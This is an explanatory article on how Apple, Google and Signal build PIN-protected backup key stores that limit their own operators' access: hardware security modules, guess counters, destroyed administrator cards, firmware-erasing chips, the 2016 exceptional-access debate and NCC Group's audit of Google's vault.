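# Encrypted backup key stores that lock out their own operators, and whether AI models could be bound the same way

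## How a short PIN can protect a backup that a company stores

An encrypted backup is a copy of a device's data that nobody can read without a secret number, called the key. Phones and messaging apps store such backups on a company's servers, and the key has to be stored somewhere too. If the company keeps the key on an ordinary server, its staff can read the backup, and so can a thief who breaks in or a court that demands a copy. If the key is only on the phone, the owner can't read the backup after losing the phone.

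Apple, Google, Meta and Signal have each built a key store, which keeps the key to a backup and releases it only to someone who enters the right PIN. A key store is supposed to protect customers from outsiders, as an ordinary password server does, and also from its operator, the company that runs it. That includes the operator's own staff and anyone who can give it orders. An AI developer would face a similar problem if it wanted to make itself unable to use its own model in some way.

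### Why a PIN cannot be the key

The simplest design would need no key store. The phone would derive the key from a secret its owner remembers, and the owner would type that secret again on the next phone. But memorable secrets are easy to guess. Walfish (2018), in *Google Cloud Key Vault Service*, puts a reasonable minimum for an encryption secret at about 70 to 80 bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random six-digit PIN has just under 20 bits. A random twelve-word phrase has 128 bits, but jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, a post on Signal's blog, calls it largely unrealistic to expect people to remember one. They would write it down and have to protect the paper.

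A six-digit PIN has one million possible values, or about 20 bits. Suppose a thief has copied the encrypted file and can test 10,000 PINs a second, a modest rate chosen for illustration. He can try them all in 100 seconds. At the same rate, a 70-bit secret would take nearly four billion years. In this attack, called offline guessing, the thief works on his own machines, so nothing limits the number of tries.

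Engineers can slow down guessing by running the PIN through a deliberately slow calculation, a technique called key stretching. This helps protect a decent password but does little for a PIN. If each guess took a second, one machine would need about eleven and a half days to try all one million six-digit PINs, and a thousand rented machines would need about 17 minutes. The owner's phone has to do the same calculation, so the delay can't be much longer than a second. Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières (2020) conclude in *SafetyPin*, a proposal for a new kind of key store, that no feasible amount of stretching can protect a six-digit PIN.

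A guess limit greatly reduces an attacker's chance of finding a short PIN. It is the number of wrong PINs after which the key store refuses to release the key or destroys it. With a limit of ten, an attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN.

People do not choose PINs at random, though. Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, had 1,220 people choose a PIN on their own smartphones, as if to lock the phone. The researchers then guessed the PINs in order of popularity, taking the order for six-digit PINs from digit strings in a leaked password list. Ten guesses were enough to find 6.5% of the six-digit PINs, about 6,500 times the rate for random ones. Ten guesses also found 4.6% of the four-digit PINs. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that two more digits help. One explanation the researchers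 offer is that people can think of many four-digit numbers, such as dates, but fewer natural six-digit ones, so they fall back on 123456 and repeated digits.

The participants were mostly young Americans taking a short online survey, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. But a later experiment with 1,010 people, reported in Munyendo, Markert and colleagues' *The Same PIN, Just Longer*, had a similar result. An attacker could guess 6.0% of the six-digit PINs in the comparison group within ten tries. Another group imagined that a new phone required a longer PIN, and nearly half of them added two digits to the end of their old one. An attacker who knew the old four-digit PIN could guess more than a quarter of that group's new PINs within ten tries.

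A limit of ten guesses therefore protects a backup far less than the figure of one in 100,000 suggests, though far more than no limit would. An operator that obeys its own limit can still make ten guesses on any customer's record, with perhaps a 6% chance of getting in. If all ten fail, the customer has no tries left either, and may find out at the next recovery.

### Keeping the count in an HSM

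A guess limit has a counter and a rule about what happens when the counter reaches ten. On an ordinary server, an administrator can reset the counter and delete the rule. Key stores therefore put both inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that holds keys and uses them only as its firmware (internal software) allows.

Details differ between companies, but generally the HSM generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a private key, which decrypts that data and stays inside the HSM. The phone generates a random recovery key and encrypts the backup with it. It then uses the HSM's public key to encrypt the recovery key together with a hash of the PIN (a scrambled form that can be compared but not easily reversed). The operator stores the result, called the escrow record, with the backup but can't decrypt either one.

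When the owner later buys a new phone, they type in the old PIN. The phone hashes the PIN, adds a new temporary key, and encrypts both so that only the HSM can read them. The HSM opens the escrow record and compares the hashes. If they match, the HSM sends back the recovery key, encrypted under the temporary key so that the operator's servers cannot read it in transit. If they differ, the HSM adds one to the counter for that record. The operator never holds a file on which it could try PINs offline.

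When an HSM breaks, its private key is lost. Operators therefore run fleets, groups of HSMs that share the same keys, or have the phone encrypt the recovery key to several HSMs, any one of which can release it. Dauterman and colleagues give five as a typical number. Both approaches keep the data recoverable if one HSM fails, but they add a risk, because each device can now open the records of millions of people. Some HSMs delete their keys when they detect tampering. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), notes in its security manual that this leaves the device unusable, so the protection reduces availability.

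The limit can also harm honest users, because someone who hijacks a customer's account could maliciously type ten wrong PINs and lock the real owner out for good. Walfish describes a second, softer defence against this, in which ordinary server software imposes a growing delay after each failure so that a hijacker cannot use up the tries in a minute.

A long, random password avoids most of these risks because its hash resists offline guessing, which gives its owner some protection even if the HSM fails. People with short PINs depend entirely on the hardware.

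### Keeping the count on an ordinary server

Signal uses an enclave instead of special-purpose HSMs. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Enclaves were first intended for copy protection, so that a media company could be sure a customer's computer would play a film and not copy it. Signal uses enclaves on its own machines to assure customers about what those machines will do.

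That assurance comes from remote attestation, which lets a distant user check which code the hardware is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave and signs it. The user's phone checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects, and only then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. If the operator has loaded a version without the guess limit, the fingerprint won't match and the phone sends nothing. The user doesn't have to trust the operator's claims about what the server runs, but does have to trust the processor's maker.

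In the scheme jlund lays out, the phone stretches the PIN and derives two values from it. One is a token that works like a password. The phone combines the other with 256 random bits to make the master key. The enclave stores the token and the random bits, gives the bits to anyone who presents the right token, and counts failed attempts. Someone who guesses the PIN still cannot rebuild the key without the random bits.

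Protecting that count from the operator is difficult. If the enclave saved its table to disk, even in encrypted form, the operator could copy the disk, use up the guesses, restore the copy and repeat this indefinitely. The table therefore has to stay in the enclave's memory. A power cut would erase it, so enclaves elsewhere must hold copies. But an operator could then start 1,000 copies, cut them off from one another and use ten guesses on each. Those 10,000 guesses would give it a one in a hundred chance against a random PIN and a much better chance against a typical one. Signal guards against this with a consensus protocol, which allows a guess only after a quorum of the copies agrees on the count. A quorum is the number of people or machines that must agree before an action is allowed.

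All of this depends on the processor isolating the enclave, and attackers have used processor flaws to read memory that was supposed to be inaccessible.

### What the limit leaves to the operator

An HSM enforces the rules in its firmware, so anyone who can change the firmware can remove the limit on PIN guesses. They can then try a million PINs as fast as the device can check them.

The US government asked for a change of this kind in February 2016, though to a phone rather than a key store. The FBI had a locked iPhone used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone's software had an optional function that destroyed the key material after ten wrong passcodes. In its *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI get around this function.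 Apple could do so by supplying a signed software file that would bypass the erase function, accept passcodes electronically and add no delay between tries beyond what the hardware imposed. The file would carry the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. The FBI would then guess the passcode itself, so Apple would not have to find it or break the encryption.

Apple refused. Three days after the order, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, in its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), argued that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply" and so should have to obey. It pointed out that Apple's website had said the company could not bypass a customer's passcode. (The government dropped the case the following month, after the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help.) Apple denied that being able to comply meant it had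 a duty to. Even if Apple was right, somebody else can ask a company that stores keys to use any ability it keeps, including one it keeps for its own good reasons.

For a key store, "ability" covers three separate powers, and a measure that removes one of them may leave the others intact.

The power to read is the ability to get stored keys out of the hardware, for instance by opening up an HSM or exploiting a flaw in an enclave. An operator with this power doesn't need to change the firmware, because it can take the escrow records away and guess PINs offline. Dauterman and colleagues worry that an employee could walk out of a data centre with one HSM, and that the theft would look like a routine hardware failure to everyone outside the company. To spread the risk, their design has the phone split its backup key into 40 shares, any 20 of which suffice, and encrypt each share to a different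 HSM. The PIN determines which 40 HSMs are used, so a thief who does not know the PIN does not know which ones to steal. The system should withstand the loss of 194 HSMs in a fleet of 3,100. It needs 50 to 100 times as many HSMs as a standard system, though cheap ones would do.

The San Bernardino case was about the power over the code. An operator with this power doesn't need to break in, because it can sign an update that the hardware accepts as genuine. In a key store whose HSMs share their keys, one such update to one device could expose every record the fleet protects.

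A phone encrypts its recovery key under a public key, and it has to be told which one to use. An operator with the power to redirect phones can substitute a public key whose private half sits on an ordinary server, and read every record that phones create from then on, however well the real HSMs work. Dauterman and colleagues say that an undetected swap immediately breaks the security of their design and of existing PIN-based systems. A phone's old records stay safe only until it makes a new one.

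Defences against redirection mostly make it harder or more visible. In the system that Walfish describes, Android accepts only public keys from a signed list. The key that signs the list stays offline, and several employees must take part to use it. The public key that verifies the list changes only with an operating system update. These measures stop a rogue engineer, but Google as a whole could still sign a different list. Dauterman and colleagues suggest a public log, which they had not yet built, of every HSM that joins or leaves the fleet. Outsiders could then notice if an operator replaced all its HSMs in a day. Neither defence would stop an operator that also writes the phone's software from shipping an update that records the PIN as the owner types it.

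### Cards, ceremonies and self-binding

On commercial HSMs, whoever holds the administrator cards often has power over the code, or part of it. These smartcards hold the keys that authorise changes to an HSM's software or settings. *Access Control*, a page from the manual of the manufacturer Entrust, describes the usual arrangement. The owner creates a set of N cards when setting up the system and gives them to different people. Any K of the cards together can authorise a change, and K is called the quorum. Entrust's *Security Worlds* advises making K smaller than N, because otherwise losing one card would leave the owner without a quorum.

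A quorum protects a company from its own employees but does little to protect customers from the company, which can tell all the cardholders to bring in their cards. A court can order the company to do this.

Destroying the cards removes that possibility. With five cards and a quorum of three, destroying any three is enough. This is self-binding, which means giving up a power so that neither a later decision nor an outside demand can make one use it. Apple says it destroyed its cards, and Google's chips achieve a similar result by erasing their keys before accepting new firmware.

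Outsiders still need some reason to believe that the destruction happened and was complete. Companies try to provide one with a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed procedure in which staff create the keys and may destroy the means of changing the system. Witnesses can check each step against the script, from loading the firmware to handing out or shredding the cards. They can confirm that three cards went into the shredder, but it is much harder to confirm that nobody copied a card beforehand or that the firmware contains no other way in. The ceremony is therefore most convincing when independent people have also inspected the code and watched from the first step.

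Self-binding has a drawback even when it works. If somebody later finds a flaw in the firmware, an operator without its cards cannot repair it. The operator has to build a new fleet and move its customers to it, which requires the power to redirect their phones by telling them to trust a different public key. An operator that gave up this power too would have to leave its customers with the flaw.

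## Apple's iCloud Keychain and the destroyed administrator cards

iCloud Keychain is Apple's service for copying passwords, passkeys and card details between a customer's devices. A phone or laptop that already has the keychain approves each new device, and Apple's servers only carry encrypted data between them. This does not help a customer who loses every device at once. For that case Apple stores an encrypted backup of the keychain, and a key store called the Cloud Key Vault releases the key to it.

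Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described the vault in *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016), a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He spoke less than six months after the court order in the San Bernardino case. The vault was meant to give backups on Apple's servers the same limit of ten wrong passcodes that an iPhone had, even if Apple itself wanted more tries.

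### Making the escrow record

Most customers use their device passcode for the vault instead of choosing a separate PIN. According to Apple's *Secure iCloud Keychain recovery*, this applies to accounts with two-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password). Customers without it create a separate code, which can be six digits, something longer, or a random string that the device generates.

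The device generates a random recovery key, encrypts a copy of the keychain with it and uploads the copy. It then encrypts the recovery key under a stretched form of the passcode. It puts the encrypted key in the escrow record, along with the maximum number of failed attempts and a verifier, which is a number that lets the vault check the passcode later without having it. The device then encrypts the record under the vault's public key and sends it to Apple.

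The HSMs hold a key that signs the vault's public keys, to prevent anyone from redirecting phones to a false one. Krstić said that this signing key never left the hardware and that every iPhone's software contained the certificate for checking its signatures.

If someone got the private key out of the HSMs, the passcode layer inside the record would add little protection, because offline guessing would open most records quickly. Katalov (2017), in *Breaking into the iCloud Keychain*, studied the system from outside for ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes software for extracting data from phones and cloud accounts. He found that the phone stretched the passcode with 10,000 rounds of hashing. Trying all one million six-digit passcodes would therefore take ten billion rounds, a small job for a modern graphics card.

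Katalov also found that accounts with two-factor authentication had a separate record for each device, and that any one device's passcode was enough for recovery. Krstić's slides show that the HSMs count failed attempts separately for each record. If both descriptions still hold, an attacker gets thirty tries at a passcode that a customer uses on a phone, a tablet and a laptop.

### Getting the keychain back

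According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, a customer who wants to recover a keychain must first log in with the account password and reply to a text message sent to a registered phone number. Katalov found that accounts with two-factor authentication instead used a login token that expired after five minutes. These checks keep strangers from using the ten tries, but they do not bind Apple, because Apple runs the login system.

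Next the new device has to prove that its user knows the old passcode. Apple uses the Secure Remote Password protocol (SRP) for this, in which neither side sends anything that would let an eavesdropper test guesses at the passcode. If the device sent a hash of the passcode, anyone who intercepted and read the hash could test a million passcodes against it.

SRP relies on raising a fixed number $g$ to a power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which Katalov says is 2,048 bits long. The remainder is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the power. All the arithmetic below uses remainders of this kind.

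At enrolment, the device hashes the passcode together with an account number and a random value, the salt. This gives a number $x$, and the verifier is $v = g^x$. At recovery, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The device picks a random number $a$ and sends $A = g^a$.
2. The HSM picks a random number $b$ and sends $B = kv + g^b$, where $k$ is a fixed public number.
3. Both sides hash $A$ and $B$ together to get a number $u$.
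4. The device computes $x$ from the passcode its user has just typed. It subtracts $kg^x$ from $B$, which leaves $g^b$, and raises that to the power $a + ux$.
5. The HSM, which has $v$ but not $x$, computes $(A v^u)^b$.

If the passcode is right, both sides compute $g^{b(a+ux)}$. They exchange hashes to confirm that they have the same number, and can then use it as an encryption key for the rest of the session. If the passcode is wrong, the device subtracts the wrong amount in step 4, the results differ, and the HSM records a failure.

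Apple's ordinary servers carry these messages and can read $A$ and $B$, but without $a$ or $b$ they can't use them to test passcodes. Someone posing as the customer can test one passcode per run. The verifier has to stay inside the encrypted record, because anyone who has it can compute $g^x$ for every possible passcode and look for a match.

The HSMs also have to agree on the failure count. They work in clusters of five that share one private key. Krstić called each cluster a club and all the clubs together the fleet. The whole fleet runs firmware signed with the same key. Each HSM keeps its own count for every record, and a recovery needs the agreement of a majority, which stops an attacker from making ten guesses at each of the five.

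Krstić described an example where a record already has four failed attempts. One HSM proposes an update and requests the others' counts. Each replies that its count is four and votes yes, provided it is not busy with another attempt. The first HSM checks that a majority has agreed and that no count has reached the limit, then tells the others to prepare to move to five. Each verifies the majority itself before reporting that it is ready. The first HSM tells them to go ahead after they report that they are ready, and each confirms its new count. The HSMs authenticate these messages with their own secret key, so the servers relaying them can't forge a vote.

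Any two groups of three HSMs out of five share at least one member. An operator that split the network in two could therefore keep only one side working, and could never assemble a majority whose members had all missed the earlier failed attempts. A cluster can keep working after losing two HSMs, but if it lost three, the remaining two could not form a majority and nobody could recover the records.

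After several failed attempts (Apple does not give the number), the record locks, and the customer has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. Support can allow no more than ten in total. After the tenth failure, the HSMs destroy the record, and Support cannot prevent this. Apple describes the keychain as then "lost forever", although a customer with a working device still has the keychain on it.

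### The cards and the blender

All of these rules are in the HSMs' firmware, which had to be signed with a particular key to run. Using that key required a quorum of administrator cards. Anyone with enough cards could have signed a version that ignored the count of failed attempts and tried every passcode against any record. That would have given broader access than the FBI had asked for, which was a way into one iPhone.

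Krstić explained that Apple got rid of this power by destroying the cards in a blender before a new fleet went into service. Staff created the cards in a key ceremony when they set up the fleet. Three organisations within Apple took custody of the cards and kept them in tamper-evident bags in separate safes. Before destroying the cards, members of all three met in a secure facility and checked the serial numbers on the bags and the cards. They attested that the card carriers had been present when the cards were made, that nobody had created any others, that the bags had stayed sealed, and that these were the original cards.

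Afterwards they attested that they had destroyed all the original cards and that nobody had used them to sign any other firmware the HSMs would load. They also said they knew of no other way to change the firmware.

Apple destroyed the cards before the fleet held any customers' records, so it never had working cards and records to use them on at the same time. If the attestations were true, Apple could no longer sign new firmware for those HSMs, even if a court ordered it to.

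Outsiders have little way to check that nobody copied the signing key before the cards were destroyed. The evidence is the word of the people involved, and the only witnesses Krstić mentioned were from Apple. Using three organisations doesn't solve this, because all three answer to the company that the design is supposed to restrain. The last attestation was also carefully worded, and it leaves open the possibility that the firmware can be changed in a way nobody in the room knew about.

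Neither Krstić's slides nor Apple's current documentation on the vault mentions an outside audit of the HSMs, whereas Meta hired outside auditors for its key store. Katalov's work gives some independent support for the parts an outsider can reach. He listed the commands that phones send to the servers in front of the HSMs, and one of them fetches a "club" certificate for the customer's account, which fits Krstić's description. But he did not see inside the HSMs. In the same talk, Krstić announced Apple's first bug bounty, initially for a few dozen invited researchers. It offered up to $50,000 for unauthorised access to iCloud account data on Apple's servers, but none of its five categories named the vault.

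Destroying the cards blocks only the official way to change the firmware. Apple says that the HSM cluster guards against other ways by deleting its private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the key. If someone forced new firmware into the HSMs, they could no longer open any records without the key.

Customers would lose their backups too. Apple says it would tell each of them that their escrow record was gone, and they could enrol again. Anyone who still has a device could do this easily, because the keychain is on the device, which can make a new record for another cluster. Someone who had already lost their only device would have no copy of the keychain left to enrol from.

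An honest repair runs into the same obstacle. AppleInsider's *Apple's security measures in iOS detailed at Black Hat conference* reported that Apple would have to commission new HSMs, take the old ones offline and update customers' devices. The old records could not simply move across, since only the cluster that holds the private key can open them, and it does so only for someone who knows the passcode. If Apple found a serious bug, it could wipe the fleet at once and lose the backups of everyone who had no device left. Or it could leave the faulty fleet running while people enrolled elsewhere. (A new fleet and a software update would also be the obvious route for a government that wanted to weaken the system.)

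### The dispute of 2016

James Comey, the FBI's director, had been asking companies to give police with a warrant a way past their encryption. Most cryptographers outside government thought such "exceptional access" would be unreasonably dangerous. About a week after Krstić's talk, Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in *Apple at BlackHat* (Tait, 2016) that Apple had just undermined the cryptographers' case. He thought the best technical objection was that nobody knew how to store a very valuable key so that a system could use it but no hacker or insider could steal or misuse it. Apple, he argued, had now done this at scale.

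Tait also saw that the vault would put courts in an unfamiliar position. A company usually resists a demand for data by saying that it lacks either the data or the keys. Apple could say that it had the data on its own computer but had deliberately locked itself out. Tait called this "autonomous non-administrable code" and wondered how far a court could go in ordering a company to disarm the self-destruct mechanism.

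Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied with a thought experiment in *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016). He imagined that Apple had kept the cards, with one copy in the safe of Tim Cook, its chief executive, and another in Comey's. Bellovin thought this would not give police access and still keep everyone else out, because the cards would have to leave the safes whenever police needed them. Someone would have to decide who could handle them, what they could decrypt, how to tell a genuine request from a forged one, and how to answer other countries that wanted the same service. Apple had avoided these decisions by destroying the cards.

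Bellovin was not sure the vault was safe even with the cards destroyed. HSMs are computers, and their code is hard to get right. If they had a flaw, someone might steal the secrets without Apple finding out. He accepted that no lesser design would have let customers recover their data with only a password while keeping a strict limit on guesses. He hoped Apple had got it right, but would not be "even slightly surprised" if it hadn't.

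A fuller reply came from fifteen researchers, including Bellovin and the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had written a well-known report against exceptional access the year before. In *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences*, Specter, Abelson and colleagues (2016) accused Tait of confusing a backup with a means of access for third parties. Only the customer could open a record in Apple's vault. A version for the police would have to accept a second message, signed with another key, telling it to decrypt. Apple sold iPhones in more than 100 countries, so there might be many such keys. They would be in constant use, whereas Apple's cards were needed only before the vault held any customer's secrets. Each use would add to the risk of theft or abuse.

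Specter and colleagues wrote that the vault "does not have any Apple-owned private key". Tait (2016) correctly replied, in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access*, that the HSMs held one and would keep it until Apple retired them. Destroying the administrator cards prevented Apple from changing the rules for using this key, but anyone who extracted it from the HSMs could still guess passcodes without limit.

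He then sketched a vault for the police. Each phone would hold its own decryption key in an encrypted envelope that only the vault could open. Investigators would have to seize the phone, extract the envelope and take it to a technician at the vault. The vault would hand over the phone's key and record the request in a log that nobody could erase. Splitting the key between vaults at several organisations would let any one of them refuse a request.

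In *Exceptional Access*, the last reply from the same fifteen researchers, Landau, Abelson and colleagues (2016) objected that this vault could open any phone that someone had in hand. Governments would have strong reasons to coerce the technicians or force Apple to hand over a vault, and China might insist on its own vault for phones sold there. The researchers added that HSM security is "rarely perfect", which is also a concern for the vault Apple actually built.

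Splitting the key in Tait's design would stop a single corrupt technician from opening a phone, and the log would preserve evidence of abuse. But the dispute was about who could satisfy the firmware's rule. Apple's vault opens a record for someone who knows the customer's passcode, while Tait's would open a phone for technicians acting without the customer. Apple could destroy the administrator cards for either vault, which would make either rule equally hard to change. If officials began to abuse Tait's version after the cards were destroyed, the company could not tighten the rule and could only shut the vault down.

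### What the vault protects today

The vault can now recover much more than passwords. Some iCloud data is end-to-end encrypted, so only the customer's own devices can decrypt it. According to Apple's *iCloud encryption*, the devices share the keys to this data the same way they share the keychain, even if the customer doesn't use iCloud to sync passwords. A customer who loses every device can recover the keys through the vault, or through a recovery contact or long recovery key if they have set one up.

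Apple's *iCloud data security overview* lists 15 categories of data that are end-to-end encrypted by default. Customers can raise the number to 25 by turning on Advanced Data Protection.

| Data in iCloud | Who can decrypt it by default | With Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, Health, Home, payment information and ten other categories | Customer's devices | Customer's devices |
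| Messages in iCloud | Customer's devices, but also Apple if iCloud Backup is on | Customer's devices |
| iCloud Backup, Photos, iCloud Drive, Notes and six other categories | Apple and the customer's devices | Customer's devices |
| Mail, Contacts and Calendars | Apple and the customer's devices | Apple and the customer's devices |

The table lists Messages as end-to-end encrypted, but Apple can read the messages of any customer who uses both Messages in iCloud and iCloud Backup with the default settings. The backup includes the key to the messages, and Apple can decrypt the backup.

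An HSM protects data from its operator only if its rules keep the operator from using the keys. Apple also keeps the keys to Photos and iCloud Drive in HSMs, but those HSMs let some of Apple's services use the keys once a customer has logged in, so Apple can restore the photos of someone who has forgotten a password.

When a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, the device sends Apple's HSMs a command to delete these keys and makes new ones for future data. Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud* describes the deletion as "immediate, permanent, and irrevocable". If the customer undoes the change, the device uploads both the old and the new keys. Apple says its servers can't make the change on a customer's behalf.

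In early 2025 the press reported that the British Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give officials access to encrypted iCloud data, including that of customers in other countries. That February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new customers in the UK. It could not turn the setting off for people who already had it, as Engadget's *Apple disables iCloud's Advanced Data Protection feature in the UK* reported, and it could not restore the keys it had deleted. Apple said these customers would have to turn the setting off themselves, after a grace period, to keep their iCloud accounts.

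Apple kept the vault in Britain, where passwords and Health data were still end-to-end encrypted in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. By then the government had reportedly replaced its first order with one limited to British users' backups, and Apple was challenging it before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. In a case brought by the privacy group Liberty, the tribunal ruled that the government must confirm it had served Apple with an order, TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reported. The technical demands remain secret. According to *Apples Datenschutzversprechen*, on the German site ifun.de, the ruling came on 19 November, and a full hearing on whether the government exceeded its powers is expected in the first half of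 2027.

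## Google's Cloud Key Vault and the chip that erases itself when updated

Android phones can back up their apps' data to Google's servers. Until 2018, the PIN, pattern or password that unlocks the screen protected this data on the phone but not in the cloud. Google changed this in Android 9 with the Cloud Key Vault, a key store that uses the backed-up phone's screen lock as its PIN.

Apple destroyed its administrator cards so that nobody could sign new firmware for its HSMs. Google can still load new firmware onto the vault's chips, but the chips erase their keys before accepting it.

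### Fleets of five chips

The vault runs on Titan, a security chip that Google designed and mounts on a plug-in card in an ordinary server. NCC Group, a security firm, audited the system before its launch. *Android Cloud Backup/Restore* (Hemmel, Meltzer and colleagues, 2018), the public report of that audit, explains that the design is meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls the server and every part of the card except the chip.

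Five chips in different data centres form a fleet and share one private key. Google adds fleets as more phones enrol, and each phone picks a fleet at random.

Staff set up each fleet in a secure room before the cards go to the data centres. Each chip generates its own key pair when it first starts. The chips use these keys to exchange secrets, from which they derive the fleet's shared keys. According to Walfish, only the chips in the fleet at that moment have its private key. If so, Google can't later add a sixth chip with altered firmware and have the other five pass it the key. It also can't replace a broken chip, so a fleet can only shrink.

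Phones get the fleets' public keys from a signed list, which has a sequence number so that nobody can pass off an old list as the current one. *Move trusted CA certs to core* (Berry, 2018), a change to Android's code, added an early version of the certificate for checking this list, to stop phones from backing up keys to "untrusted devices".

### Making and opening an escrow record

A phone can create an escrow record only right after its owner unlocks it, because Android keeps the PIN in memory only briefly. The phone generates a random recovery key and encrypts it with a key derived from a hash of the PIN. It then encrypts the result with the fleet's public key and uploads it. The recovery key protects a second key, which protects the keys to each app's backups. The phone can therefore change its recovery key without re-encrypting and re-uploading all the backups.

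To restore the backup on a new phone, the owner types in the old phone's PIN. The new phone encrypts a hash of the PIN, together with a temporary key called the claimant key, so that only the fleet can decrypt them. This message, called a recovery claim, includes a one-time number so that nobody can reuse it. A chip then tries to decrypt the inner layer of the escrow record with the hash. If the PIN was right, the chip sends back the recovery key, encrypted with the claimant key. If it was wrong, the chip adds one to the record's failure counter, and after ten failures the chips reject any further claim on that record.

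Walfish's account above differs slightly from that of Hemmel and colleagues, who write that the chip removes only the outer layer of encryption and the phone uses the PIN to remove the inner one.

Google's phones send a hash of the passcode, encrypted so that only the fleet can decrypt it, while Apple's protocol sends no hash. This makes little practical difference, because anyone who could decrypt the hash would have the fleet's private key and could already guess most PINs offline from the escrow records.

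The failure counters are stored outside the chips, where Google's servers could try to restore used guesses by replacing the counters with an older copy. To prevent this, the chips encrypt the counters and arrange them in a Merkle tree, in which a single value at the top depends on every entry below. Each chip also has an internal counter that can only go up, and an old copy of the tree no longer matches it.

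Apple's HSMs vote on every attempt, so nobody can make ten guesses at each one. Neither Walfish nor Hemmel and colleagues explain how Google's five chips maintain a shared count. If each chip counted separately, an insider who could isolate the chips from one another would have fifty guesses. Google (2022) has since claimed that the limit cannot exceed ten attempts, "even by an internal attack", but did not explain how the chips enforce it.

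A phone that replaces its recovery key normally keeps the same failure counter, so the replacement doesn't give an attacker new guesses. The phone may switch to a new counter when the owner changes the PIN or when Google publishes a new list of fleets. The second case leaves a small gap, because if Google kept the old escrow records and fleets, each new list could give it another ten guesses at an unchanged PIN.

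### Erasing the keys before an update

Google protects the guess limit through Titan's boot loader, a small program that runs before the firmware and controls which version the chip starts. Google altered it to wipe the chip's stored data, including the fleet's private key, before installing any update.

If a court ordered Google to write firmware without the guess limit, Google could write, sign and install it, but installing it would erase the chip's key, and the escrow records would be as unreadable as before. Updating the chips one at a time wouldn't help, because an updated chip could not get the old key back from the others. *Google and Android have your back by protecting your backups* (Kensinger, 2018) concluded that nobody, including Google, could read a customer's backed-up app data without the passcode.

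Walfish compares an update to destroying the chips and replacing them with new ones. Google therefore can't fix a bug in a working fleet without losing the keys. It has to set up a new fleet with the corrected firmware, add the new public key to the signed list and wait for phones to make new escrow records. The old fleet accepts no new customers but still serves people who need to recover a backup, until Google eventually erases it. Anyone who has lost their phone and not yet restored the backup depends on the faulty fleet.

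NCC Group's auditors saw such a move under way in August 2018. Google was moving customers who were testing the beta version of Android off a fleet that ran the second-newest firmware. Another fleet, on the newest firmware, was ready but not yet in service. Apple would have to make much the same move if it found a bug, but it could not reuse its chips as Google can.

Erasure also gives a malicious insider a way to destroy backups. Someone who installed any update on all five chips could make every escrow record in the fleet useless. The auditors left insider sabotage out of their assessment, partly because Google could delete the backups from its own servers anyway.

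The protection covers only existing escrow records. It would not stop Google from redirecting phones to a new fleet with no guess limit.

### Signing keys that many developers had

Titan checks a digital signature before it runs firmware. Hemmel and colleagues found that the vault's chips accepted signatures made with development keys, which were "widely available to Google developers". A leaked signing key would have seriously compromised Apple's vault, but Google designed its vault on the assumption that the signing keys were not secret.

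This can work partly because updating a chip's firmware erases its keys, so a developer who signs rogue firmware and installs it on a working chip destroys the keys he was after. But a new chip holds no keys yet, so erasure doesn't protect against rogue firmware installed before the chip joins a fleet. The chip could then receive the fleet's keys during setup and later leak them.

An update log is meant to expose rogue firmware updates. Each chip records the firmware installed on it and signs the record with a new key that it generates at each update. Anyone checking the fleet can compare the log with the versions Google meant to install. The log does not block a rogue update, so somebody has to read it before customers start using the fleet.

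The log also depends on the first firmware being uncompromised. Hemmel and colleagues warn that a chip that arrived with compromised software could in theory subvert the first installation and, through it, every later one. Google knew about this weakness and accepted it in the vault's first version.

A secret copy of the signing key would defeat Apple's method but would matter much less in Google's. Google's customers have to trust the boot loader and the log instead, but a reviewer can examine both. The auditors did examine the boot loader, though their public report does not describe a test confirming that updating a chip erases its keys. The log is not public, so outsiders need Google's help to check it.

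### What NCC Group tested

The auditors worked from 9 July to 3 August 2018, mostly at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. They mainly considered attacks by a rogue employee with administrator access to the production servers or physical access to the machines. They assumed this employee could copy anything stored on Google's servers, steal a card and try to break open its chip, but could not learn the customer's PIN in some other way or send a special update to the customer's phone.

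They found two critical flaws in the firmware. The first, in the function that runs after a fatal error, let an attacker read any part of the chip's internal memory, possibly including the secret keys. The second let an attacker make unlimited guesses at a PIN. Either flaw could have defeated the vault without a firmware change, so the erasure rule would not have helped.

Google's engineers fixed both flaws during the audit, before the vault launched, and the auditors checked the repairs. Fixing them a few years later would have meant moving a huge number of phones to new fleets.

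The auditors otherwise thought highly of the code. Google had formally verified some of the cryptographic arithmetic, tried to keep the firmware small, and had a tool that sent malformed input to the chip's commands to find errors. Two critical flaws remained despite these efforts, which supports Bellovin's warning about the code in Apple's vault and makes the lack of a published audit of Apple's HSMs harder to dismiss.

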